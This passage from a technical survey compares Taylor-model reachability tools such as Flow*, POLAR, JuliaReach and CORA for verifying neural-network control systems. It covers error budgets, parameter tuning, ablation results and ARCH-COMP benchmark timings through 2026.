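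JuliaReach avoids this by using the zonotope only as the network's input. It keeps the Taylor model of the state, turns the network's output zonotope into a Taylor model for the commands, and joins the two. This preserves the dependencies between the state variables. With $m$ commands, each command's Taylor model has at most $m + 1$ terms plus an interval, however large the network is. The state's polynomials do not get shorter, so they still need a degree limit.

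The connection between state and command is lost because the commands' Taylor model has its own variables. For the one-dimensional plant in the first section, this would widen the bounds on the next state from $\pm 0.15$ to $\pm 1.95$. But if there are several commands, they stay connected to each other, which matters for a vehicle that steers and accelerates at the same time.

Splitting the initial set can compensate for lost precision, since a smaller set leaves less dependence to lose. On a unicycle model with four state variables and 50 control steps, JuliaReach just missed the proof for one variable when it started from the whole initial set. With the set split into 24 pieces, it took 93 seconds at order 10. Sherlock, a tool that approximates the network with a polynomial in the state, needed no splitting but took 526 seconds. On an oscillator whose network had three hidden layers of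 100 neurons, JuliaReach had to split so heavily that it took 2,040 seconds, compared with 30 for Sherlock. On an airplane model with 12 state variables and six commands, JuliaReach finished 20 control steps in 29 seconds without splitting, while Sherlock's enclosures diverged after ten steps.

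## Setting order, step size, threshold and queue length together

A Flow\* user has to choose an order, a time step, a cutoff threshold and a largest acceptable remainder. Symbolic remainders add a queue length. In their 2013 Flow\* paper, Chen and colleagues describe the integration of nonlinear systems as "often quite fragile" and say that users must choose the tool's parameters carefully. Most of the settings determine how much new error a step adds, but how much error is acceptable depends on how later steps change it.

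### An error budget

Suppose every step adds an error $s$ to the remainder and multiplies the error it inherits by a growth factor $L$. If the initial set has no remainder, the error is $s$ after one step and $s + Ls$ after two. After $m$ steps it is

$$s\,(1 + L + \cdots + L^{m-1}) = s\,\frac{L^m - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $ms$ if $L = 1$. The table shows the result for 100 steps.

| Growth factor $L$ | Final error for $s = 10^{-6}$ | Largest $s$ for a final error of 0.01 |
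|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1.5 | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | $10^{-20}$ |

With $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds $10s$, however long the run. With $L = 1$, making $s$ ten times smaller allows ten times as many steps. With $L = 1.1$, the same reduction allows only about 24 more steps, and with $L = 1.5$ about six more. The last row of the table cannot be achieved in double precision, because rounding alone adds errors of about $10^{-16}$.

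Each of these limits implies a cutoff threshold. A polynomial in 12 state variables has up to 1,820 terms at order 4. If the tool sweeps it once per step and most of its terms lie just below the threshold, $s$ is about 1,820 times the threshold. A final error of 0.01 then requires a threshold of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for $L = 0.9$, $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for $L = 1$ and $4 \times 10^{-11}$ for $L = 1.1$. Most swept terms are much smaller than in this worst case, but the ratios between the three thresholds stay the same.

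Flow\* uses one threshold throughout the run, but the effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. With $L = 1.1$, the first eight steps contribute more than half of the final error, so a strict threshold is most useful early in the run. With $L = 0.9$, early errors shrink and the last steps matter most.

### Growth in a loop that contracts

The growth factor describes the computed remainder, which can grow even while the machine's real deviations shrink. In the linear loop $x^+ = ax + bu$ with the controller $u = -kx$, a real deviation changes by the factor $|a - bk|$ at each step. If the tool treats the errors in $x$ and $u$ as independent, the remainder changes by the factor $|a| + |bk|$. In the cubic example, $a = 1$ and $bk = 0.5$, so the factors are 0.5 for a real deviation and 1.5 for the remainder.

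Rotation has a similar effect. Suppose each step shrinks the state by 10 percent and turns it by 45°. Boxing the remainder at every step gives $L = 0.9 \times 1.41 = 1.27$. If the state turns by only 5° per step, $L$ is 0.975, because the shrinking outweighs the wrapping effect.

This gives a rough rule for the queue length. If the tool boxes the remainder only once every $M$ steps, the remainder is multiplied by at most $0.9^M\sqrt 2$ over those steps, which is below 1 when $M \ge 4$. With $n$ variables, boxing can widen the remainder by up to $\sqrt n$, so keeping the factor below 1 with 12 variables requires $M$ to be at least 12. If each time step shrinks the state by only 1 percent, $M$ must be at least 124. The rule assumes equal damping in all directions, and the damping has to come from the plant. If it comes from the network, no queue length helps, because POLAR turns the network's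 remainder into a plain interval at every control step.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* documents such a case. Its method, like Taylor models, combines a polynomial with an error box. In one family of test systems, whose damping varies with the state, simulated states eventually converged to a point, but the computed enclosures exploded once they were about 1 wide. This happened with both Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. The paper attributes it to boxing at every step.

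### What has to fit inside the guess

The Picard check, which a tool uses to confirm its guess for a time step's remainder, makes the settings depend on each other. Anything the tool truncates or sweeps during the check adds to the new remainder, which must lie inside the guess.

Take the plant $\dot x = x^2$ with a time step of 0.1 and a candidate polynomial that stays within $[-1, 1]$. Let $T$ be the bound on everything the tool truncates or sweeps. An error of up to $r$ in $x$ changes $x^2$ by at most $2r + r^2$, so a guess of $\pm r$ passes if

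$$T + 0.1\,(2r + r^2) \le r.$$

For $T = 0.001$, every guess from 0.00125 to about 8 passes. Smaller guesses fail because they leave no room for the removed terms, and larger ones fail because of the $r^2$ term. Enlarging a failed guess therefore stops helping beyond about 8, and Chen has the algorithm stop once the guess exceeds a set limit.

The state's range also matters. If the candidate polynomial ranges over $[-4, 4]$, the smallest valid guess is four times as large. If it ranges over $[-5, 5]$, no guess is valid at any order or threshold, and the tool has to shorten the time step.

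A high threshold can leave little room in the guessed remainder, as the line-circuit test on Flow\* 1.2 shows. With two variables, Chen and colleagues used a guess of $\pm 10^{-3}$ and a threshold of $10^{-12}$, a billion times smaller. With 10 or 12 variables, they used $\pm 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$, so a hundred terms just below the threshold could fill the guess if they went straight into the remainder. Terms that the tool sweeps while evaluating the differential equation take up much less room, because it then multiplies them by the time step.

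### Runaway growth

In a control loop, $s$ and $L$ vary. A larger remainder widens the input range of every neuron, which makes the activation polynomials less accurate and adds a larger error at the next control step.

The $\tanh$ neuron from the section on POLAR had an input of half-width 0.15, and its order-2 polynomial was off by at most 0.00066. The error grows roughly as the cube of the input's width. Suppose a loop multiplies its remainder $E$ by 1.1 at every control step and adds the activation error for an input of half-width $0.15 + E$. The table compares this loop with one that adds a constant error of 0.00066 per step.

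| Control steps | Constant error per step | Error grows with the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 45 | 0.47 | 14 |

A tool can cap the neuron's error because $\tanh$ stays within $[-1, 1]$, but by the time this cap takes effect, the enclosure of the command contains little information about the state.

A rise in the ratio between successive remainders is an early warning. With a constant error per step, the ratio falls towards 1.1. In the last column, it falls to 1.13 around step 25, then rises to 1.23 at step 40 and 1.95 at step 44. A tool with adaptive settings shows other signs, such as time steps that keep halving or an order that stays at its maximum.

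*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* reports this pattern for TORA, a standard benchmark in which a network steadies an oscillating cart. The researchers enlarged the published initial set 82-fold and compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4. The two enclosures differed in width by at most 10 percent through the first five control steps. The Taylor enclosure was 1.7 times as wide after seven steps and 3.6 times as wide after nine. At step ten its width reached 196 and the run failed, while the width of the Chebyshev enclosure stayed below 16.

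Raising the Taylor degree from 4 to 8 made little difference. With either degree, the method completed ten control steps only when the initial set was at most about 76 times the published width. Narrowing the set helped far more. At 52 times the published width, the enclosures lasted 32 control steps with degree 4 and 33 with degree 8, while at 40 times they lasted more than 640.

### Higher order or smaller steps

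In their 2015 paper on Flow\* 1.2, Chen and colleagues advise users to combine high orders with large time steps. They usually prefer to tighten a result by raising the order rather than shortening the step.

Chen's example $\dot x = \sin x$, with order 3 and a time step of 0.02, supports this. The smallest guess that passes the Picard check is about $\pm 0.0045$. Halving the time step lowers it to $\pm 0.0021$, but the tool then needs two steps to cover the same period, and with $L = 1$ their errors add up to $\pm 0.0042$. This gains almost nothing because most of the error comes from a truncated term in $x_0^3$, whose contribution is proportional to the step length. Order 4 keeps this term and reduces the error to about $\pm 0.0005$. The number of possible terms rises from 10 to 15, so a full multiplication takes 2.25 times as many coefficient products. Doubling the number of steps would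 increase the computation by a similar factor.

Shorter steps are more effective when most of the error comes from high powers of time, as it does when the initial set is tiny. At order 4, halving the step makes a truncated $t^5$ term 32 times smaller, so its total over twice as many steps is 16 times smaller. But more steps mean more boxing, which can cancel the gain for a rotating plant unless the tool stores remainders symbolically.

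With many variables, raising the order takes much more computation. For 12 state variables, going from order 3 to order 4 can increase the number of coefficient products 18-fold. This is why Chen and colleagues recommend a higher cutoff threshold beyond six variables. Their threshold of $10^{-7}$ for 12 variables fits the error budget above if $L$ is 0.9, but it is twice the worst-case limit for $L = 1$ and 2,500 times the limit for $L = 1.1$. The resistors in their circuit dissipate energy, so old errors probably shrink. For a plant that is unstable without its controller, the same threshold could make the enclosure too wide to be useful.

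The length of a control step is part of the system, whereas the length of a time step is a setting of the tool. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out that more frequent commands usually give engineers better control, but that earlier studies of an aircraft taxiing system could prove safety only for a smaller region as the frequency rose. The method they discuss divides the state space into cells and encloses the reachable states in whole cells at each step. The error from this rounding does not shrink with the length of the step, so taking more steps adds more error.

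### Adaptive time steps

A fixed time step must be short enough for the hardest part of a trajectory, which wastes time on the rest. With adaptive steps, the user sets a shortest and a longest step and a largest acceptable remainder. Flow\* tests whether this remainder passes the Picard check and halves the step if it fails. The 2013 version always tries the longest step first, whereas the algorithm in Chen's thesis starts from the previous step and lengthens it by 10 percent. After one halving, the thesis algorithm needs eight successful steps to regain the original length.

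If the step falls below the minimum, the run fails. The 2013 version then advises the user to allow shorter steps, accept a larger remainder or raise the order.

Chen also tested adaptive steps, with the order fixed, on the three systems used to test adaptive orders. The widths are again those of the first state variable at the end of the run.

| System | Acceptable remainder | Fixed step | Adaptive step |
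|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | $\pm 10^{-5}$ | 15.9 s, width 0.0096 | 4.7 s, width 0.0113 |
| Lorenz | $\pm 10^{-8}$ | 767.5 s, width 0.895 | 522.5 s, width 1.399 |
| Rössler | $\pm 10^{-4}$ | 176.7 s, width 1.401 | 143.9 s, width 1.478 |

The adaptive runs took 30 to 81 percent of the time. The extra width was about 170 times the acceptable remainder for the Brusselator, 770 times for the Rössler system and 50 million times for the Lorenz system. These ratios are consistent with the error budget, because the Lorenz system greatly amplifies small differences. Its initial set was only 0.002 wide.

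The acceptable remainder therefore limits the error $s$ of a single step but does not guarantee the final accuracy. Chen and colleagues warn that adaptive methods work well only if the user makes this remainder small enough. On the hybrid systems in the 2013 paper, adaptive steps made the runs 1.9 to 4.8 times faster, and the tool still proved every safety property.

### Splitting the initial set

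A user can divide the initial set into smaller boxes and verify each one separately instead of raising the order. Halving every width makes a term of degree $d$ smaller by a factor of $2^d$. At order 3, the largest truncated terms typically have degree 4 and become 16 times smaller. The polynomials do not get longer, and the boxes can be verified in parallel.

The drawback of splitting the initial set is the number of boxes. Halving every width produces four boxes with two variables but 4,096 with 12. By comparison, going from order 3 to order 4 increases the number of coefficient products 18-fold. Chen tested the trade-off on a pendulum hanging from a spring, which has four state variables. VNODE-LP, the solver that does not track the initial state, failed on the whole initial set but finished in 1,218 seconds when each variable's range was divided into ten parts, giving 10,000 boxes. Flow\*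 took 532 seconds on the undivided set at order 6, and Chen considers the two enclosures comparable.

A tool can use fewer boxes by splitting only where necessary. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* halves only the widest variable, and only after a run fails. On an oscillator with state-dependent damping, Taylor polynomials needed two boxes and took twice as long for a set that Chebyshev polynomials handled without splitting. Both methods had to split two larger sets. Taylor polynomials needed three boxes for the first and four for the second, while Chebyshev polynomials needed two and three.

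Splitting can also happen during a run. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss) approximates the plant by a linear system at each step and splits the reachable set to control the resulting error. Each piece may need splitting again later, so the number of pieces can keep growing.

The TORA results suggest that splitting is especially effective against runaway growth, since a set 23 percent narrower lasted at least 20 times as long. Splitting helps less with cancellation that the tool has already lost. In the cubic example, halving the initial set makes the truncated $x^5$ term 32 times smaller, but the growth factor stays at 1.5, so the remainder reaches the same size only eight or nine control steps later.

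### Automatic tuning

Automatic tuning is most advanced for linear plants, where a tool can calculate in advance how an error will spread. The algorithm in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) keeps the total error below a bound that the user chooses, as long as it is allowed to skip simplifying the sets. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) describes how to divide such a bound among the steps. At each step, its algorithm starts with the previous step length and halves it until the accumulated error plus the new error is within the amount allowed by the end of that step.

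In *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues tune the time step for nonlinear plants together with the other settings, including the size of the set representation. They analyze how the step length affects both the error of one step and the error accumulated over the run. Their algorithm replaces the plant with a linear system plus an uncertainty. It starts with a guess for the size of this uncertainty and enlarges the guess until it contains the computed uncertainty.

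Wetzlinger and colleagues' method does not cover tools like Flow\*, which use Taylor models. They leave these out because Taylor models approximate the solution, while their method approximates the differential equation, and they consider the algorithms too different to tune in one framework. They still expect some of their ideas to carry over.

Newer Taylor model tools still leave most settings to the user. In DiffReach, the tool from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, the user sets the time step, the order, the initial guess for the remainder, the number of refinement rounds and the window for symbolic remainders. DiffReach automatically enlarges a failed remainder guess but does not choose the other values.

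DiffReach can, however, help adjust the network, because its computations are differentiable and a training program can calculate how each weight affects the width of the enclosures. Training adds a penalty for wide enclosures to the usual objective and lengthens the prediction period as it proceeds. It can then favour networks whose errors grow more slowly in DiffReach's arithmetic, which no choice of order or threshold can achieve for a finished network.

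## Measured cost and accuracy over long runs

Most published comparisons of running time are between whole tools, which differ in too many ways to show what a single technique contributes. The best evidence on single techniques comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran POLAR repeatedly on one problem, switching its techniques on and off.

### A quadrotor with and without each technique

The plant is a quadrotor with 12 state variables for its position, velocity, angles and rotation rates. A sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets three commands every 0.1 seconds. POLAR has to prove that the altitude lies between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control steps (five seconds).

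The positions and velocities vary at the start, but the angles and rotation rates are exactly zero. A coordinate with a single starting value adds no terms, so the polynomials for the state at the end of a control step have at most 28, 84 and 210 terms at orders 2, 3 and 4, the limits for six variables. These limits are far lower than they would be if all 12 state variables varied at the start, which makes the problem easier.

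The runs differ in order and in the radius of the initial set (its half-width in each varying coordinate). They also differ in whether POLAR uses symbolic remainders inside the network and whether it may choose a Bernstein polynomial where that gives a narrower result than a Taylor polynomial. Each cell shows the width of the altitude's remainder after the last control step, in units of $10^{-4}$, and the running time.

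| Radius | Order | Taylor only | Symbolic remainders | Bernstein option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.5, 229 s | 1.3, 233 s | 6.8, 228 s | 1.2, 231 s |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5.2, 273 s | 0.65, 251 s | 5.0, 274 s | 0.65, 251 s |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4.9, 332 s | 0.62, 270 s | 4.7, 336 s | 0.62, 270 s |
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 23, 319 s | 100, 325 s | 11, 289 s |
| 0.1 | 3 | 18, 352 s | 2.2, 287 s | 17, 349 s | 2.2, 287 s |
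| 0.1 | 4 | 16, 431 s | 1.9, 304 s | 15, 427 s | 1.9, 304 s |
| 0.2 | 2 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.2 | 3 | 90, 721 s | 19, 412 s | 78, 670 s | 16, 394 s |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50, 761 s | 9.2, 403 s | 47, 728 s | 8.1, 396 s |
| 0.4 | 2 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.4 | 3 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 370, 1,271 s |

Symbolic remainders make the largest difference. At radius 0.05 and order 3, they reduce the width from $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$, a factor of eight. At radius 0.2, the factor is only about five, which is consistent with the method working best when neuron inputs have narrow ranges.

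The Bernstein option alone narrows the remainder by 4 to 13 percent in the runs that also succeed with Taylor polynomials. Two other runs, one at radius 0.1 and order 2 and one at radius 0.4 and order 4, succeed only with the Bernstein option. Each run evaluates 9,600 activation functions (192 neurons in each of 50 control steps). In the successful run at radius 0.4, POLAR chose a Bernstein polynomial for 3.25 percent of them, or about 312.

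With symbolic remainders at radii 0.05 and 0.1, POLAR never selected a Bernstein polynomial at orders 3 and 4. In these cases, the running times with and without the Bernstein option are the same to the second, although computing the rejected candidates should take some time. The two columns of times may therefore come from the same runs.

The benefit of a higher order depends on the radius. At radius 0.2, with symbolic remainders, raising the order from 3 to 4 halves the remainder's width, from $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$ to $9.2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the run takes slightly less time. At radius 0.05, the same change narrows the remainder by only 5 percent, so most of the error there must come from something other than truncation.

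The radius of the initial set has the largest effect on the remainder. With both techniques at order 4, doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the remainder by about 3, doubling it again to 0.2 by about 4, and doubling it to 0.4 by 46. A truncated term of degree 5 grows only 32-fold when the radius doubles, so the existing remainder was probably contributing to its own growth. At a radius of 0.4, the remainder is 0.037, almost a third of the goal region's width, which leaves little room for a larger initial set.

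Huang and colleagues also varied the network at radius 0.05, using two to five hidden layers with 64 to 200 neurons each. POLAR verified every network they tried, and they conclude that it works well on deeper and wider networks. The running time grows much faster when they enlarge the initial set than when they enlarge the network.

The ablation covers one plant and, except in the tests of network size, one controller. It does not vary the cutoff threshold, the time step or the plant's queue length. It measures only the remainder of one state variable, not the full width of the enclosure.

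### Why the tighter method can be faster

Symbolic remainders require extra computation but usually reduce the total running time. At radius 0.05, they add 4 seconds at order 2 but save 22 seconds at order 3 and 62 at order 4. At radius 0.2, they save 309 seconds at order 3 and 358 at order 4, which is more than 40 percent of the running time.

The extra matrix products take little time compared with the polynomial arithmetic. Huang and colleagues attribute the savings to tighter enclosures, which leave fewer states to explore. This probably saves time in two ways. A wide remainder in the command widens the range of the plant's states, so a guessed remainder is more likely to fail the Picard check and the tool has to try again. Wider ranges also raise more terms of the plant's local expansion above the cutoff threshold, so later multiplications have more terms to process. The paper does not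 break down the running time, so it is unclear how much each effect contributes.

The baseline that Wang and colleagues built from α,β-CROWN and Flow\* is a more extreme case, because it passes only ranges between the network and the plant. On the small test case from the first section, it ran for 230 to 507 seconds, depending on the controller, without verifying any of them. POLAR-Express verified each of the four controllers in less than three seconds. α,β-CROWN bounds the network quickly, so Wang and colleagues attribute the long runs to the wide sets in the plant analysis.

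### POLAR against Verisig 2.0

Huang and colleagues report that Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three control steps on the quadrotor at radius 0.4. At the fourth step, the remainders of the network's output reached $10^{15}$. A sigmoid neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the weights of the last layer alone would have given a far tighter bound.

The likely cause is the use of Taylor polynomials for neurons with wide input ranges. POLAR with Taylor polynomials alone also failed at this radius at every order. A fairer comparison would include the smaller radii, where this version of POLAR mostly succeeded, but Huang and colleagues report Verisig 2.0's result only for radius 0.4.

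Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same quadrotor, and Verisig 2.0 failed during the first control step after 17,939 seconds, also about five hours. They do not explain why it did not get as far as in the earlier test.

POLAR and Verisig 2.0 are about equally accurate on small problems. Both papers report that the tools' enclosures almost coincide on several of these systems, although POLAR takes less time. One exception is a two-variable system with a tanh controller, which POLAR verifies but Verisig 2.0 does not. The system's initial set is 0.2 wide in both coordinates, twice as wide as in the small test case.

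Huang and colleagues report that POLAR is on average 8 times, and up to 71 times, as fast as the next fastest tool. The 71-fold difference is for an oscillator with a mixed ReLU and tanh network, on which ReachNN\* took 1,413 seconds and POLAR took 20. ReachNN\* had run out of memory on the original machine, so the researchers timed it on another one. POLAR is 1.1 to 17 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 on the problems both tools solve.

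### How much depends on tuning

POLAR's results can also be compared across the two papers, because the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express is the same as POLAR for networks without ReLU neurons, and both teams used a six-core 2.2 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory. The first tests in the table are by Huang and colleagues, and the later ones are by Wang and colleagues.

| Problem | POLAR, first tests | POLAR, later tests | Verisig 2.0, first tests | Verisig 2.0, later tests |
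|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test case, sigmoid | 23 s | 1.1 s | 70 s | 27 s |
| Oscillator, sigmoid | 30 s | 0.8 s | 121 s | 24 s |
| Cruise control, tanh | 312 s | 4.5 s | 5,045 s | 1,980 s |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 194 s | 10.6 s | unknown | unknown |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 1,271 s | 1,007 s | unknown | unknown |

Between the first tests and the later ones, POLAR became 69 times as fast on the cruise control problem. The method was the same, so most of the speedup must have come from different settings or better code. Verisig 2.0 became only about 2.5 times as fast on that problem, even though it could use only one core in the first tests and several threads in the later ones. As a result, POLAR went from 16 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 to more than 400 times as fast.

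Wang and colleagues tuned every tool themselves, aiming for similar enclosures, and then compared running times. This is reasonable, but several of them had also developed POLAR and knew its settings best. Verisig 2.0's developers reported 1,512 seconds on one core for a cruise control problem with a network of the same size, less than a third of the 5,045 seconds in the first tests. They used a different machine, so tuning may explain only part of this gap. The quadrotor result is harder to attribute to tuning because Verisig 2.0 failed by such a wide margin.

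### Where range-only tools keep up

Wang and colleagues also tested tools that they classify as enclosing only ranges. The table compares these with POLAR-Express on 12 threads.

| Problem | Control steps | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test case, sigmoid | 35 | 0.9 s | 6.7 s | 16.9 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 variables (B2), sigmoid | 10 | 0.5 s | 1.1 s | unknown | 0.3 s |
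| 2 variables (B3), sigmoid | 60 | 4.1 s | 2.6 s | 17.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Cruise control, tanh | 50 | 2.8 s | 3.7 s | unknown | 10.1 s |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 30 | 8.6 s | 1.9 s | 19.9 s | 121 s |
| Spacecraft docking, tanh | 120 | 45.5 s | 33.5 s | 37.3 s | crashed |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 50 | 529 s | invalid | unknown | crashed |

CORA was faster on three of these problems. It represents states as polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials whose variables need not be the coordinates of the initial set. These sets can be curved and can capture some dependence between state variables, so CORA preserves more than the term "range-only" implies.

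Attitude control suits such tools because its initial set is only 0.01 wide in each coordinate, so little dependence can be lost. The docking problem has a nearly linear plant, and the spacecraft's velocity starts at a single value. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach's enclosure exploded after 25 control steps.

CORA's result on the quadrotor is invalid, however narrow the computed enclosure, because simulated trajectories left it. Wang and colleagues also found that CORA's results on a three-variable system differed from those of the other tools. RINO crashed because of divisions by zero. A proof by one of these tools therefore depends on correct code as well as correct mathematics, and simulations can expose only some of the mistakes.

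### The settings POLAR used in competition

POLAR took part in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP in 2022, and the report by Manzanas Lopez (2022) lists its settings.

| Problem | Controller | Time step | Order | Cutoff threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | ReLU, 5 × 20 | 0.1 | 3 | $10^{-6}$ | 1.9 s |
| Oscillator | ReLU, 3 × 100 | 0.025 | 7 | $10^{-6}$ | 502 s |
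| Oscillator | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 0.1 | 4 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.39 s |
| Unicycle | ReLU, 1 × 500 | 0.05 | 3 | $10^{-6}$ | 4.8 s |
| Attitude control | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 0.1 | 3 | $10^{-5}$ | 10.5 s |
| Quadrotor | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 0.005 | 4 | $10^{-6}$ | 647 s |
| Spacecraft docking | tanh, 2 × 256 | 0.05 | 4 | $10^{-8}$ | unknown |

The Bernstein polynomials had order 4 for the quadrotor and order 2 for all other problems. The threshold was $10^{-6}$ for most problems, whether the plant had two state variables or 12. In Chen's benchmarks without neural networks, it was $10^{-12}$ for systems with two or three variables. A higher threshold makes sense with a network, because replacing a single activation function can add an error of $10^{-4}$ or more, which makes terms near $10^{-12}$ negligible.

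The threshold may also explain why a higher order barely helps in the ablation at radius 0.05. If those runs used $10^{-6}$ as well, POLAR would sweep a degree-4 term unless its coefficient before scaling exceeded 0.16. At radius 0.4, a coefficient of 0.00004 would be enough to keep it.

Sweeping could account for much of the remaining error. At radius 0.05 and order 4, the altitude's remainder is $\pm 3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ with symbolic remainders. Sweeping 31 terms just below the threshold would add about that much if later steps did not change their size. Running the ablation with several thresholds would test this.

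The oscillator with the ReLU controller was the hardest problem after the quadrotor. POLAR used order 7 and split the initial set into 36 boxes, each of which took about 14 seconds. CORA verified the same problem in 11 seconds without splitting. Because ReLU has a kink, using smaller boxes helps more than raising the order.

On the quadrotor, POLAR took 647 seconds and CORA took 3,943, but each team used its own computer. POLAR ran on an Apple M1 with 8 GB of memory, and CORA ran on a Windows machine with an Intel i7. POLAR's time was also about half the 1,271 seconds reported in its own paper, so a twofold difference between tools in such results is little evidence that one is faster.

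### The competition from 2024 to 2026

Verisig took part in ARCH-COMP in 2019 and again in 2021. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists preconditioning and shrink wrapping among Verisig's extensions. Neither Verisig nor POLAR entered in 2024, 2025 or 2026, so the reports for those years do not compare them with current tools, although the organisers now run all entries on the same hardware.

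Five tools competed in 2024: CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach and NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). A new tool, immrax, replaced GoTube in 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results close to those of 2024, with slightly shorter running times for CORA and NNV on some problems.

The 2026 entrants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table shows results from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) next to POLAR's from 2022. POLAR's times come from a different machine, so only large differences are meaningful.

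| Problem | POLAR, 2022 | CORA, 2026 | CROWN-Reach, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1.9 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Oscillator, ReLU | 502 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Oscillator, sigmoid | 0.39 s | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| Unicycle | 4.8 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 10.5 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 647 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |

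POLAR's old times are still competitive on the easier problems but not on the two hardest. CORA's time for the quadrotor fell from 3,943 seconds in 2022 to 215 in 2024 and 33 in 2026. The 2024 and 2026 runs used the shared hardware, so the improvement between them comes from the software and its settings. CORA's team says it tuned the parameters for every problem in 2026.

Taylor models are still used, but mainly for the plant. CROWN-Reach, for example, encloses the plant with Flow\* and replaces the network with linear bounds, which it combines symbolically with the Taylor models. This keeps the command's polynomial as short as a degree limit of 1 would. To compensate for the lost curvature, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into boxes, 1,024 of them for the quadrotor. It processes the boxes in parallel, but its proof of the quadrotor was still the slowest in 2026.

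Between 2022 and 2026, JuliaReach reduced the orders it used for the oscillator with the ReLU controller from 8 to 3 in time and from 3 to 1 in the initial state. It also raised the error tolerance from $10^{-10}$ to 0.03 and kept the same 240 boxes. For the unicycle, it reduced the order in time from 10 to 3, and the run time fell from 93 to 7 seconds. The lower orders are only part of the reason for the faster runs, because the developers also rewrote their Taylor model libraries before the 2026 competition. Sasaki and colleagues credit the rewrite with reducing the time for the ReLU oscillator from 232 to 66 seconds within a year.

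JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for its full initial set in either year. It succeeded only when the starting positions and velocities were within $\pm 0.004$, a hundredth of the original width.

JuliaReach's running times also depend on which run is timed. On the sigmoid oscillator, Wang and colleagues measured 19.5 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds in the 2026 competition. They timed the first run, whereas JuliaReach by default reports a repeat run after a warm-up. The Julia language compiles code when it first runs, which probably explains much of the difference. The first run's time is relevant for a single proof, while the later times are relevant for a monitor that repeats the calculation as a machine operates.

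Competition results differ in what they establish. GoTube verified the quadrotor in 7.9 seconds in 2024, but its guarantee is statistical, with 90 percent confidence. Immrax treats the network as if it updated its command continuously instead of holding it for a control step. This changes the outcome for the single pendulum, where the controller satisfies the requirement with held commands but violates it with continuous ones.

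### How long the runs are

Most of the competition's problems last between 10 and 50 control steps, so they provide little evidence of how remainders behave over hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues tested POLAR-Express on somewhat longer runs, including 150 control steps of the mountain car, which took 3.1 seconds to compute. The mountain car has only two state variables, and only its position varies at the start, within an interval of width 0.03.

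The competition has one much longer problem, a cart that balances a pole. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 control steps. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation rate must stay within $\pm 0.001$. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" in 2026. CORA proved the property in 227 seconds, but only with the initial set shrunk to 40 percent of its original width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of control steps makes the enclosures too wide, which would be consistent with a remainder that loses its dependence on the state each time the network acts.

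No one has proved the competition's version of spacecraft docking safe since it was added in 2022. It lasts only 40 control steps, but the starting positions span 36 metres in each direction, compared with 2 in the version that POLAR-Express solved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a nonlinear limit on speed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA computes its enclosure without using the safety condition, and the enclosure still explodes while simulated trajectories appear stable. JuliaReach can now prove safety if the range of starting velocities is halved.

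The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs each. Tools that analyse networks without a plant can handle much larger ones.

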